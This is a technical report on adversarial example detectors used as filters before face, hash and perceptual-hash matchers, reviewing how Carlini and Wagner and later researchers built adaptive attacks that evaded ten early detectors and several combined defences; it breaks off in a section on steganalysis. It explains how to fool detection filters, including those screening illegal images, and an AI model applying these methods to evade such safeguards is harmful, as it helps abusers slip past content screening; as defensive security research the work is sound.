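# Adversarial example detectors as filters in front of image matching systems, and how they fare against adaptive attackers

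## How a detector sits in front of an image matcher

An image matching system, or matcher, compares a submitted image with stored references and decides whether any of them match. Phones use matchers to recognise their owner's face, search engines use them to find similar pictures, and online platforms use them to catch new copies of known illegal images. Many matchers use neural networks, which can give a wrong output for an image that someone has deliberately altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example.

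An adversarial example detector is a separate classifier or statistical test that looks for traces of adversarial alteration in an image. Designers put it in front of the matcher as a filter. Because the model behind it does not need retraining, a detector can be added to any existing system, as Massoli, Carrara and colleagues pointed out in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019). However, an attacker who can fool the matcher may be able to fool the detector too.

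### From submission to decision

Suppose someone submits a photograph to a face verification system. In the usual pipeline, which Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, lay out, software first locates the face, then aligns it to standard coordinates, extracts a list of numbers from it and compares that list with the stored one. (Face researchers call the program that locates the face a "face detector", which is a different thing from an adversarial example detector.)

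A filter adds one step before matching. The detector gives the image a score, which is higher when a perturbation is more likely, and the system compares the score with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the image goes on to the matcher, which treats it as it would without the filter. If the score is above the threshold, the system responds in whatever way its designer has chosen.

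The simplest option is to reject any image the detector flags. In *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval*, Xiao, Wang and Gao (2023) run three tests on each search query and reject it if it fails any of them. Another option is a purifier, a model that tries to remove the perturbation so that the image can still be matched. *FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020) purifies only flagged faces. Deb, Liu and Jain argue that purifying every image would alter genuine faces and cause the matcher to reject real users. *MagNet* (Meng, 2017) combines the two options, rejecting images that look very unlike natural ones and purifying the rest.

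A flagged image can also go to a human reviewer. Upload screening already uses human review, though there it follows a match. In its *Statement* (2026), the UK communications regulator Ofcom decided to recommend that certain services use automated matching to find intimate images shared without consent. Under the UK's *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice for user-to-user services*, a provider may remove matched content at once or review it first, depending on how much it trusts the technology, and human moderators should check a suitable proportion of what the system finds. A platform could presumably send images flagged by an adversarial example detector to the same moderators.

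How an image is prepared can greatly affect whether an attack works. Earlier evaluations shrank the whole perturbed photograph and fed it straight to the recogniser. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) compared this with realistic alignment and cropping on the same files. The success rate of one standard attack fell by 30.5 percentage points from 54.8%, while that of a second attack, which spreads its changes differently, fell by only 6.9 points from 92.9%. An attack can therefore look far stronger on the whole photograph than it is on the crop the matcher receives. The same probably goes for detectors, because one trained on whole photographs and one trained on crops have different pixels to work with.

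### Three kinds of matcher

Nearly all matchers follow one rule. For a submitted image x and a reference r,

match(x, r) = yes if similarity(x, r) ≥ τ, and no otherwise,

where τ is the match threshold. Matchers differ in how they turn an image into something comparable and in how they measure similarity.

**Face embeddings.** A neural network f turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar faces get nearby lists. The matcher then takes the cosine similarity of the two lists,

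cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the lists point in the same direction. For ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, Deb and colleagues set τ at 0.36, the value at which the system wrongly accepts 0.1% of pairs showing different people. Some papers use a distance instead. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, declare a match when the squared Euclidean distance between two embeddings is less than a threshold. The two rules are equivalent, because embeddings scaled to length 1 satisfy ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2cos(a, b). The distance threshold of 1.432 that Yang and colleagues computed for their copy of ArcFace corresponds to a cosine of 0.284. It differs from 0.36 at least partly because they chose it for the best overall accuracy on a standard test set, with no fixed rate of false accepts in mind.

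For search over millions of images, deep hashing makes the representation more compact by keeping only the sign of each network output. Each image becomes a code of K values, each +1 or −1. The Hamming distance between two codes a and b is the number of positions at which they differ, which equals ½(K − a · b). For example, two 64-bit codes that differ at four positions have a dot product of 60 − 4 = 56, so their distance is ½(64 − 56) = 4. A search system usually returns the k nearest images in the database instead of applying a fixed threshold τ, so the cut-off is the distance to the k-th result.

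**Perceptual hashes** are short digests that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) gives a simplified example that converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into a 5 × 5 grid, and writes 1 or 0 for each square depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average of all the squares, producing a 25-digit hash. Two images match when the distance between their hashes is within a set limit. With PDQ, a 256-bit hash from Meta, two unrelated images differ at about 128 positions on average, and a difference of 30 or less is a confident match. Perceptual hashing compares how images look without identifying what they show. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two near-identical photographs of different hamburgers may.

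With a higher τ, the matcher accepts fewer false matches but misses more true ones. A value that suits one setup may not suit another. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that face-privacy researchers had copied the same four thresholds from paper to paper since 2021. Those thresholds gave roughly the intended 1% false accept rate on aligned crops, but 2.3% to 5.4% on whole images. A threshold that is too low makes it harder for an attacker to avoid a match and easier to obtain one, which biases the results for the two kinds of attack in opposite directions.

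### Two attacks with opposite aims

In an evasion attack, the attacker starts from an image x that correctly matches a reference r and looks for an altered version x′ whose similarity to r is below τ. Face recognition papers call this dodging or obfuscation. In a false-match attack, the attacker starts from an x that correctly fails to match r and looks for an x′ whose similarity to r is at least τ. This is called impersonation for faces and a collision for hashes. In both cases x′ must stay within a perturbation budget, the largest change from x that the attacker may make.

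Deep-hashing papers classify attacks slightly differently. Xiao and colleagues describe an untargeted attack, which pushes the code of x′ as far as possible from the code of x, and a targeted attack, which pulls it towards a code the attacker chooses. An attacker can also plant the altered image in the database instead of submitting it as a query, so that a shopper searching for one product gets an advertisement for another. A filter that checks only incoming queries would not examine the planted image.

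Some people perturb images to protect their privacy rather than to commit crimes. The attacks in Parlayıcı and colleagues' study are meant for people who post photographs of themselves and do not want face recognition systems to index them. A detector would treat their photographs like any other evasion attempt.

How much a flag helps the defender depends on whether the attacker is attempting impersonation or evasion. Against impersonation at a locked door, rejecting the flagged image is enough, since the impostor stays outside. Evasion is harder to handle because the flag shows that someone has tampered with the image, but not which reference it should have matched. On an upload platform, refusing the image may be enough. But if a camera is checking passers-by against a watch list, discarding the flagged image means the system records no match, as the attacker wanted. The defender then needs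 a purifier or a human to recover the identity. Attackers can also cause false matches against a list of banned images. Ofcom notes that an attacker can perturb a harmless picture so that it matches harmful material. If the platform blocks whatever the detector flags, it blocks the harmless picture whether or not the detector catches the perturbation.

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

The budget is commonly measured with one of three distances. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, L2 is the Euclidean distance over all pixel values, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. Many experiments use L∞. Xiao and colleagues, for example, use a budget of 8, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

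Within that limit the attacker wants the change that does the most damage, and the standard way to search for it is projected gradient descent. The attacker first picks a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The gradient of the loss then shows, for every pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower that number. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
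2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value by a small fixed step, up or down, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any pixel value has left the budget, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection,

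xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))).

With a budget of 8 and a step of 1, a pixel that starts at 120 can reach 128 in eight rounds, and the projection cancels any further rise. Xiao and colleagues ran 100 such rounds per image.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how well this search works. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images, and the final loss values for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better. These experiments do not rule out a rare perturbation with much higher loss that the search never reaches, but they help explain why so many evaluations use this attack.

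Researchers developed these attacks largely against classifiers, which assign each image a label from a fixed list. The loss measures how badly the output fits the correct label, and the attack succeeds once another label scores highest. Face recognition systems usually use the network only to extract features, then make the decision by comparing those features, as Massoli and colleagues explain. Yang and colleagues therefore replace the label loss with the distance between the embeddings of x′ and r. An attacker maximises that distance to evade recognition or minimises it to impersonate someone, and the rest of the loop stays the same. For deep hashing, attackers also have to work on the continuous numbers that the network produces just before taking their signs, because the sign step leaves no usable gradient.

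Massoli and colleagues found that attacks whose loss targets features fooled face verification more effectively than attacks whose loss targets a label. Deb and colleagues note that detectors developed for object recognition often fail when the network under attack is a feature extractor. They also measured how often ArcFace, with no defense, accepted two photographs of the same person when the false accept rate was held at 0.1%. It accepted 99.82% of these pairs without an attack and 4.91% after a projected gradient descent attack.

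### When an attack succeeds

Once a detector is in place, fooling the matcher is only half of the attacker's job. Write s(x′) for the detector's score and t for its threshold. An evasion attack succeeds when one image x′, within the budget, satisfies both

similarity(x′, r) < τ and s(x′) < t.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner count an attack on a classifier as successful only if the classifier mislabels the image and the detector classifies the same image as natural. For a false-match attack on an image matcher, the first condition becomes similarity(x′, r) ≥ τ, where x′ is the attacker's image, r is the reference image and τ is the match threshold. An attacker can look for an image that meets both conditions by running the usual search on a loss that covers both models.

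In a pipeline without a purifier, an attack succeeds only if the same image gets past the detector and fools the matcher. If 90% of an attacker's images fool the matcher and 10% get past the detector, the attack's success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, depending on how many images do both. With a purifier, an attack can also succeed if the image triggers the detector but still fools the matcher after purification.

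### Detection rates and rare attacks

Two numbers describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial images that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of natural images that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither is very informative without the other. The detection rate also depends on which attacks are counted. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) counts only those that turned a correct classification into a wrong one, which seems right because a perturbation that doesn't cause an error does no harm.

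Even a low false positive rate can make a filter impractical if attacks are rare. If 1,000,000 images arrive and 10 are adversarial, a detector with a 5% false positive rate flags about 50,000 harmless images. Even if it also catches all ten attacks, only about one flagged image in 5,000 is adversarial. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each flagged image would need nearly 140 hours. A 5% rate is realistic for research papers, and Xiao and colleagues report their main results at that rate.

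Recent detectors can do much better. VoteAlign, which protects the image-text matching model CLIP, flagged 27 of 100,000 natural images and caught 99.97% of successful projected gradient descent attacks. At that rate, the same million images would produce about 270 false alarms, which a small team could handle, although false alarms would still outnumber attacks by 27 to 1. The detection rate comes from Wan and Yang's tests, in which the attacks were designed to fool only CLIP, not to evade VoteAlign.

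The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does with flagged images. Wrongly rejecting fifty thousand users would probably put a commercial service out of business. If the system purified their images instead, it would use some extra computing time, and the purifier might damage some genuine images too badly for them to match.

A false positive rate measured on one collection of images may not hold on another. Wan and Yang set each detector's threshold on ordinary photographs, aiming for 0.5% false positives, then tested the detectors on other kinds of images. GeoLID, an older method, flagged 57% of unattacked satellite images. Resetting its threshold with satellite images reduced false positives to 0.2% but also lowered the detection rate from 84% to 29%. VoteAlign had no false positives on the same 2,000 satellite images with either threshold.

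### What the attacker knows

Any detection rate holds only for a particular kind of attacker. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds by what the attacker knows about the detector.

A zero-knowledge attacker targets the matcher or classifier and does not know that a detector is present. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute detector and attack that, and the resulting images often work on the real one too. A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters. An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular detector, so both limited- and perfect-knowledge attackers can mount one.

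Carlini and Wagner treat the zero-knowledge test as the minimum for any detector, since a detector that fails it will also fail the others. The limited-knowledge test is worth running only when a detector resists the zero-knowledge attacker but not the perfect-knowledge one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also says that defences need testing against strong adaptive attacks, and notes that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

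Papers often use the terms white-box, black-box and gray-box instead, but these are less reliable. NIST defines gray-box as a range between full knowledge and almost none. Xiao and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows everything about the hashing model but is unaware of the detector, which is a zero-knowledge attacker. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) uses the term in much the same way. Meng's gray-box attacker knows everything about the defence except its parameters, which makes it a limited-knowledge attacker and considerably harder to defend against. "White-box" can also mislead. Wan and Yang's attacker has white-box access to CLIP but is a zero-knowledge attacker with respect to the detector. From here on, this report uses Carlini and Wagner's three names for attackers, whatever label a paper gives them.

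## Ten early detectors and the attacks that defeated them

In 2016 and early 2017, researchers published seven papers proposing ten ways to detect adversarial examples. Most of the papers reported high detection rates. Carlini and Wagner then wrote a separate attack for each detector and defeated all ten. Six of the detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed even when the attacker was unaware of them. The ten detectors are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still test new ones in much the same way.

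All ten detectors protected classifiers. Carlini and Wagner tested them on two collections of very small images. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes, each 32 × 32 pixels. Carlini and Wagner's undefended classifiers correctly labelled 99.4% of MNIST digits and 91.5% of CIFAR-10 images.

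### Measuring a detector by the distortion it forces

Projected gradient descent fixes a perturbation budget and looks for the most damaging change within it. Carlini and Wagner used an attack of their own that works the other way round. The attacker chooses a wrong label t and looks for the smallest change that produces it, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

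Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i, the network's raw score before it is converted into a probability. The loss ℓ is positive while some other label outscores t, reaches zero when t ties with the highest-scoring other label, and stops falling once t leads by κ. An attacker chooses a larger κ to get a more confident mistake. The constant c sets the weight on fooling the network relative to keeping the change small, and the attack finds a good value by trial and error.

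This attack nearly always finds an adversarial example, so its success rate is a poor measure of a defence. Carlini and Wagner therefore also measured the mean distortion, the average L2 distance between an original image and its adversarial version. A detector has some value if it forces the attacker to make bigger changes, especially if people can notice them. Against an undefended MNIST classifier, the mean distortion was 2.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.07.

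### Second classifiers

The most direct way to build a detector is to train a network on examples of both kinds of image. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, used this approach:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on natural images.
2. Attack it with every training image, so that each natural image gains an adversarial twin.
3. Train a second network to tell the natural images from the adversarial ones.

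Gong and colleagues reported over 99% accuracy and found it difficult to disguise adversarial images from the second network.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, built the detector into the classifier. They retrained the whole classifier with an extra label for adversarial images, so a digit classifier had eleven labels instead of ten. On MNIST, the new classifier assigned the extra label to about 99.9% of images from the fast gradient sign attack, a crude method that takes one large step along the gradient, and to 0.5% of natural images. Accuracy on natural digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

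*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that is a small network branching off from a middle layer of the classifier. It takes that layer's output, not the image, as input and estimates the probability that the image is adversarial. Metzen and colleagues first trained the classifier, then froze it and trained the detector on equal numbers of natural and adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the detector was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, for every attack strong enough to push the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

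All three detectors learn from examples of particular attacks, and the original experiments already showed that they can miss adversarial images unlike those examples. When Grosse and colleagues trained on fast gradient sign images, their detector caught only 9.6% of images from JSMA, a slower attack that changes only a few pixels. Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained on large perturbations did badly on small ones. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Gong's detector had the same fault.

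Metzen and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew about the detector and followed a weighted mixture of two gradients, one for fooling the classifier and one for lowering the detector's score. With a weight of 0.3 or 0.4 on the detector, the classifier's accuracy fell below 30% and the detector did little better than guessing. They then retrained the detector against this attacker, drawing the weight at random during training, and its accuracy stayed above 70% at every weight. This was encouraging, but the test used the same kind of attack as the training.

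Carlini and Wagner retrained the three detectors and tested them with their stronger attack. Against an attacker unaware of the detectors, Gong's caught 98% of adversarial images on MNIST and Grosse's caught 98.5%. On CIFAR-10, where neither team had claimed success, catching 70% of attacks meant also flagging 40% of natural images. Metzen's detector caught 99% of the simple attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the stronger ones, with a false positive rate of 28%. A filter that rejected more than a quarter of genuine images would be useless for most matchers, even if no attacker adapted to it.

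### Joining the classifier and the detector into one function

Grosse's detector is an extra label in a retrained classifier, so an attacker can defeat it by running the usual attack on that classifier with any of the ten digits as the target. The attack succeeded every time, and the mean distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Gong's defence has two separate networks, and the attacker must fool both with the same image. Let Z_F be the classifier's logits for its N labels, and let Z_D be the detector's raw score, which is positive for images it classifies as adversarial. Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into a single function G with N + 1 outputs:

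G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ (the extra output, number N + 1)

Suppose the classifier's highest score is 10. If Z_D is 0.5, the extra output is 1.5 × 10 = 15, which is higher than any ordinary label's score, so G labels the image adversarial. If Z_D is −0.5, the extra output is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so G keeps the classifier's label. This works as long as the highest score is positive. So when G labels an image t, the classifier has chosen t and the detector has passed the image. The attacker can replace Z with G in the loss and run the attack as before.

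Other formulas would give the same labels, but many would make the search fail. The attack uses a single constant c to balance distance against loss, and the best c is roughly 1 divided by the size of the loss's gradient. If that size varies enormously from one image to the next, no single c works for every image.

Carlini and Wagner built G from the detector's raw score, Z_D, and kept it mostly linear because the detector's probability, 1/(1 + e^(−Z_D)), flattens out at both ends. The probability's slope is 0.25 at Z_D = 0 but about 0.000045 at Z_D = 10, more than 5,000 times smaller. A value of c large enough to shift an image at Z_D = 10 would be thousands of times too large near 0, where the attack would then give almost no weight to keeping the change to the image small. Raw scores usually vary by only about a factor of ten.

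Against Gong's detector on MNIST, the attack on G succeeded 100% of the time with a mean distortion of 2.31, about 13% more than with no detector. On CIFAR-10 the increase was under 5%. The same construction defeated Metzen's detector, with distortion rising 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, even the larger distortion changes each value by only about one brightness level out of 255 if spread evenly over the image. Carlini and Wagner trained their copy of Metzen's detector the same way as Gong's, so their result apparently doesn't cover the version Metzen and colleagues hardened against adaptive attackers.

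A matcher has no list of labels to extend, so G does not apply to it directly. An attacker who adds a detector term to the loss on embedding distance still faces the scaling problem, because one term can outweigh the other.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped very little. To imitate an attacker with limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one copy of each defence on each half, and tested whether images built to fool the first copy also fooled the second. With Grosse's defence, they did so 98% of the time at a mean distortion of 5.3, compared with 98% at 5.1 without any detector. Attacking an unseen model requires much more distortion than attacking a known one, but the detector increased the distortion needed by only 4%.

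For Metzen's detector, where the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, 84% of images transferred. A larger κ raised this to 98%, for 28% more distortion. (The paper gives the dataset for this test as MNIST, although its other tests of Metzen's detector use CIFAR-10.)

Researchers still train detectors of this kind. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a particle physics study, a detector trained only on simulated events wrongly flagged some clean events from real experiments. At strict thresholds, only about 80% of clean events passed.

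### A signal that came from blank borders

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a detector that used a statistical test instead of a trained network. It relied on principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much their weights vary across the training images. The first patterns account for most of the differences between images, and the last for almost none. Adversarial images had unusually high variance among their weights on the last patterns, so the detector flagged images for which this variance was high.

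Hendrycks and Gimpel reported their detector's AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random natural one. Guessing gives 50%. Against the fast gradient sign attack, the detector's AUROC was 100% on all three of their datasets. Against an attack with many small steps, it was 100% on MNIST and 92.8% on CIFAR-10. They also tried to evade the detector by adding a penalty to the attack that kept the variance within one standard deviation of the natural average. With this penalty, the attack produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images.

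On MNIST, every fast gradient sign image lay more than ten billion standard deviations from the natural average. Carlini and Wagner traced this suspiciously good result to the way MNIST was made. Its creators centred smaller pictures of digits on a 28 × 28 grid, so the pixels around the edge are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 patterns describe mostly these edge pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. A typical attack changes every pixel slightly, including those at the edge, and the detector was picking up these edge changes.

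An attacker who knows this can leave the margin unchanged. Carlini and Wagner generated adversarial digits that changed only the earlier patterns, and the detector missed them. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no blank margin, they found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images even when the attacker did not try to evade detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel had measured 92.8% on that dataset, probably because their attack made larger changes. In slides for a talk on the study, Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers should separate the artefacts of one attack from the intrinsic properties of adversarial examples. A designer's own failure to break a detector also seems to be weak evidence that it is secure, since Hendrycks and Gimpel may have chosen a penalty that made the search too hard.

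If adversarial examples depended on the last patterns, discarding those patterns would be a strong defence. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal proposed this in 2017, training a classifier on only the first K pattern weights. Carlini and Wagner built 26 versions with different values of K. The best version kept 25 patterns, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the version that kept all 784. But Bhagoji's design used a simple type of network that is easy to attack. Almost any undefended convolutional network, the standard type for images, was harder to fool than the best of the 26 versions. When Carlini and Wagner applied the same reduction to images before passing them to a convolutional network, it made no difference to robustness.

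Xin Li and Fuxin Li ran principal component analysis on the output of each of the network's convolutional layers, gave each layer its own simple classifier, and accepted an image only if every classifier passed it. In their tests on larger photographs, the first classifier alone caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST, it caught 62% with 37% false positives. Because any one classifier could reject an image, false positives accumulated across the layers, and the full system rejected 92% of natural MNIST images and 98% of natural CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner didn't repeat the test on large photographs, but they cite other work that found classifiers for such photographs even easier to attack.

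### Comparing an image with the training data

Two more detectors test whether images could have come from the same source as the training data. Grosse and colleagues proposed one of these alongside their extra label. It uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far a batch of images, taken as a group, differs from natural ones. They found that 50 adversarial images were usually enough for confident detection, though JSMA on MNIST required 100.

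Carlini and Wagner's attack produced images that differed much less from natural ones on this statistic. The test could not distinguish 100 of their adversarial digits from natural ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images, the entire test set. The test would be a poor filter in any case, because it does not identify which images in a batch are adversarial. Grosse and colleagues themselves found that it became less reliable when attackers hid a few adversarial images among many natural ones.

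The other test works on single images. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the idea that an attack moves an image away from its true class without quite making it a typical member of the wrong one. Let φ(x) be the output of the classifier's last hidden layer, which is much like a matcher's embedding. If the classifier gives x the label t, the detector computes

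K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² ),

summing over all training images s with label t. Each training image close to x adds nearly 1 to the total, and each distant one adds almost nothing. A low total therefore means that x looks unlike the images whose label it received. The constant σ sets how close counts as close. Feinman and colleagues combined this kernel density score with a second measure, described below, and reported AUROCs of 85% to 93% on several datasets.

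On CIFAR-10 the density score failed completely. Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its closest adversarial version, and 80% of the time the adversarial version had the higher density, meaning it looked more typical than the original by this measure.

On MNIST the detector usually caught ordinary adversarial digits, and the adaptive attack took two stages. Carlini and Wagner first found one of these digits. They then started a second search from it, with an extra penalty that disappeared once the digit's density was above that of half the training images. The attack got past the detector with a mean distortion of 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice the changes.

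In the second search, they computed the density from only 100 randomly chosen training images to save time. This suggested that an attacker might not need the defender's data at all. They then gave the defender 95% of the training data and the attacker the other 5%. The attacker built a separate density estimate from that 5%, and the attack worked just as well.

### The detector that survived a badly built attack

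The second measure from Feinman and colleagues uses dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. Engineers normally use it only during training. Feinman and colleagues left it on, ran the same image through the network many times and measured how much the answers varied. They expected the network to give steady answers for natural images and to waver on adversarial ones. If yᵢ is the list of class probabilities from run i, and there are T runs, the uncertainty is

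U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖yᵢ‖² − ‖ (1/T) Σ yᵢ ‖².

If every run gives the same output, U is 0. If half the runs assign probability 1 to one label and the other half assign probability 1 to another, the first term is 1, the second is 0.5, and U is 0.5. The detector flags an image when U is above a threshold.

With 30 runs per image and a threshold of 0.02, Carlini and Wagner's reimplementation of the detector caught 96% of simple attacks on MNIST with under 1% false positives. It also did quite well against their attack when the attacker was unaware of the detector, catching 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Unlike most of the other detectors, it did better on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset.

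For their first adaptive attack, they constructed G as before but replaced the detector's raw score with U minus the threshold. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. If they had stopped there, they might have reported that the defence resisted an attacker with perfect knowledge.

The attack itself was at fault. U is computed from probabilities, which vary by several orders of magnitude, so again no single c worked and the search rarely made progress. The second attempt left U out of the loss. It used several fixed copies of the network, each with a different random selection of units switched off, and minimised the average of the ordinary loss over all the copies. An image that gets the same wrong label from enough copies will very probably get it on any further random run, which makes U small without the attacker having to calculate it.

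The second attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed a mean distortion of 3.68 on MNIST, up from 2.05, and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times the undefended figure. The changes were nearly visible on MNIST but still imperceptible on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner tried the adversarial digits on a network trained on different data, 90% still worked, and raising the distortion to 4.23 increased that to 98%.

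Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken. An attacker who knows all the network's parameters but cannot predict which units will be off is in nearly the same position as one who has never seen the network. They thought randomisation was the most promising direction for future work, particularly if someone could stop adversarial examples from transferring between models. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2022 paper, still describes detection by kernel density and dropout uncertainty as the most robust of ten defences against white-box attacks. Attackers did need the most distortion to evade these two on MNIST, but Carlini and Wagner defeated each of them separately.

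Blurring, the last of the ten defences, was much weaker. Li and Li replaced each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it before classifying the image. This restored the correct label for 80% of adversarial digits from an attacker who didn't know about the blur. But this averaging is a convolution, so an attacker can treat it as another layer of the network and compute gradients through it. Carlini and Wagner did this, and their attack needed no more distortion on average than it did without the blur.

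Carlini and Wagner ended with advice for anyone proposing a new defence. Designers should test it with a strong multi-step attack, since most detectors that caught the simple attacks failed against better ones. They should also build their own adaptive attack, test on more than MNIST, and publish their code, which only three of the ten teams had done. Finally, they should report the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

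### Combining weak detectors

Hendrycks and Gimpel had expected attackers to get past any single detector, and suggested combining several, because an image altered to pass one test might become easier to detect with another. *Adversarial Example Defenses*, a follow-up the same year by He, Wei, Carlini and colleagues, tested this idea on three combined defences.

The first was feature squeezing, by Xu, Evans and Qi, which compares the classifier's class probabilities for an image and two simplified versions of it. One version has fewer colour levels, which removes small changes spread over many pixels. The other replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The detector flags the image if any two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold. Xu and colleagues reported 99.74% accuracy against simple attacks by an attacker unaware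 of the detector.

He et al. attacked each simplification separately, then the combination. Rounding colours leaves no usable gradient, so they searched using the network without rounding, checked after every step whether the rounded image also fooled it, and restarted many times from random points. For the combined detector, they followed the gradients of two copies of the network, one given the image and the other its smoothed version, and kept only images that also passed the full detector. Every attack in the table succeeded on all the test images.

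| Defence | Mean distortion, MNIST | Mean distortion, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, defeating the combination required 23% more distortion than defeating colour reduction alone. The table gives colour reduction to two levels on MNIST and eight on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 the combination appeared weaker than colour reduction alone, which is unexpected because an image that passes the combined detector should normally fool the colour-reduced version too. The attack on colour reduction alone was probably inefficient, and an attacker needs less distortion than the 0.945 reported. The adversarial CIFAR-10 images also looked less suspicious than the originals, with an average detector score of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

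The second defence, by Abbasi and Gagné, combined one general classifier with a set of specialists, each trained on only some of the labels. An attacker would have to fool the general classifier and every relevant specialist at once, and any disagreement would lower the system's confidence. Recognising ten digits takes 21 networks. Warren He and colleagues added up the losses of the networks that could output the target label and found adversarial versions of every test digit, which the system classified with more confidence than it averaged on natural digits. The mean distortion was 3.87, only 6% more than an equally confident attack on a single network needed.

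Both of these defences have parts designed to work together. For the third, He and colleagues combined three unrelated detectors, Gong's, Metzen's and Feinman's kernel density score, and flagged an image if any one of them did. The attack took little new work. They replaced Z_D in G with the highest of the three detector scores and ran the usual search on CIFAR-10. Combining the detectors raised the mean distortion from 0.11 to 0.18, an improvement of roughly 60%, but a distortion of 0.18 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is less than one brightness level out of 255.

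Warren He and colleagues suspected that the three detectors shared weaknesses, so they built adversarial images to fool each one alone and tested them on the other two.

| Images built to evade | Also evaded Gong's | Also evaded Metzen's | Also evaded Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

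Feinman's density score added almost nothing to the other two detectors, since it missed over 90% of the images that had evaded either of them. Gong's and Metzen's detectors each caught about half of the images built to evade the other, which would help against an attacker who knew about only one of them. But an attacker who knew about all three could search for images that evaded them all, and there were many. He et al. left open the possibility that a better-chosen combination would work.

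## Detectors borrowed from image forensics and steganalysis

Steganography means hiding a message in an ordinary-looking file, and steganalysis means working out which files contain one. In the simplest kind of image steganography, the sender encodes the message by raising or lowering some pixel values by one brightness level. People cannot see these changes, so steganalysts developed statistical tests to detect them. Between 2018 and 2020, several forensic researchers tried these tests on adversarial examples.

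### Why a perturbation resembles a hidden message

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a pixel is fairly easy to predict from the ones around it. A message hidden in the photograph disturbs this relationship. In *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued that an adversarial perturbation disturbs it in the same way. They took the idea from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who had described adversarial examples as "a sort of accidental steganography".

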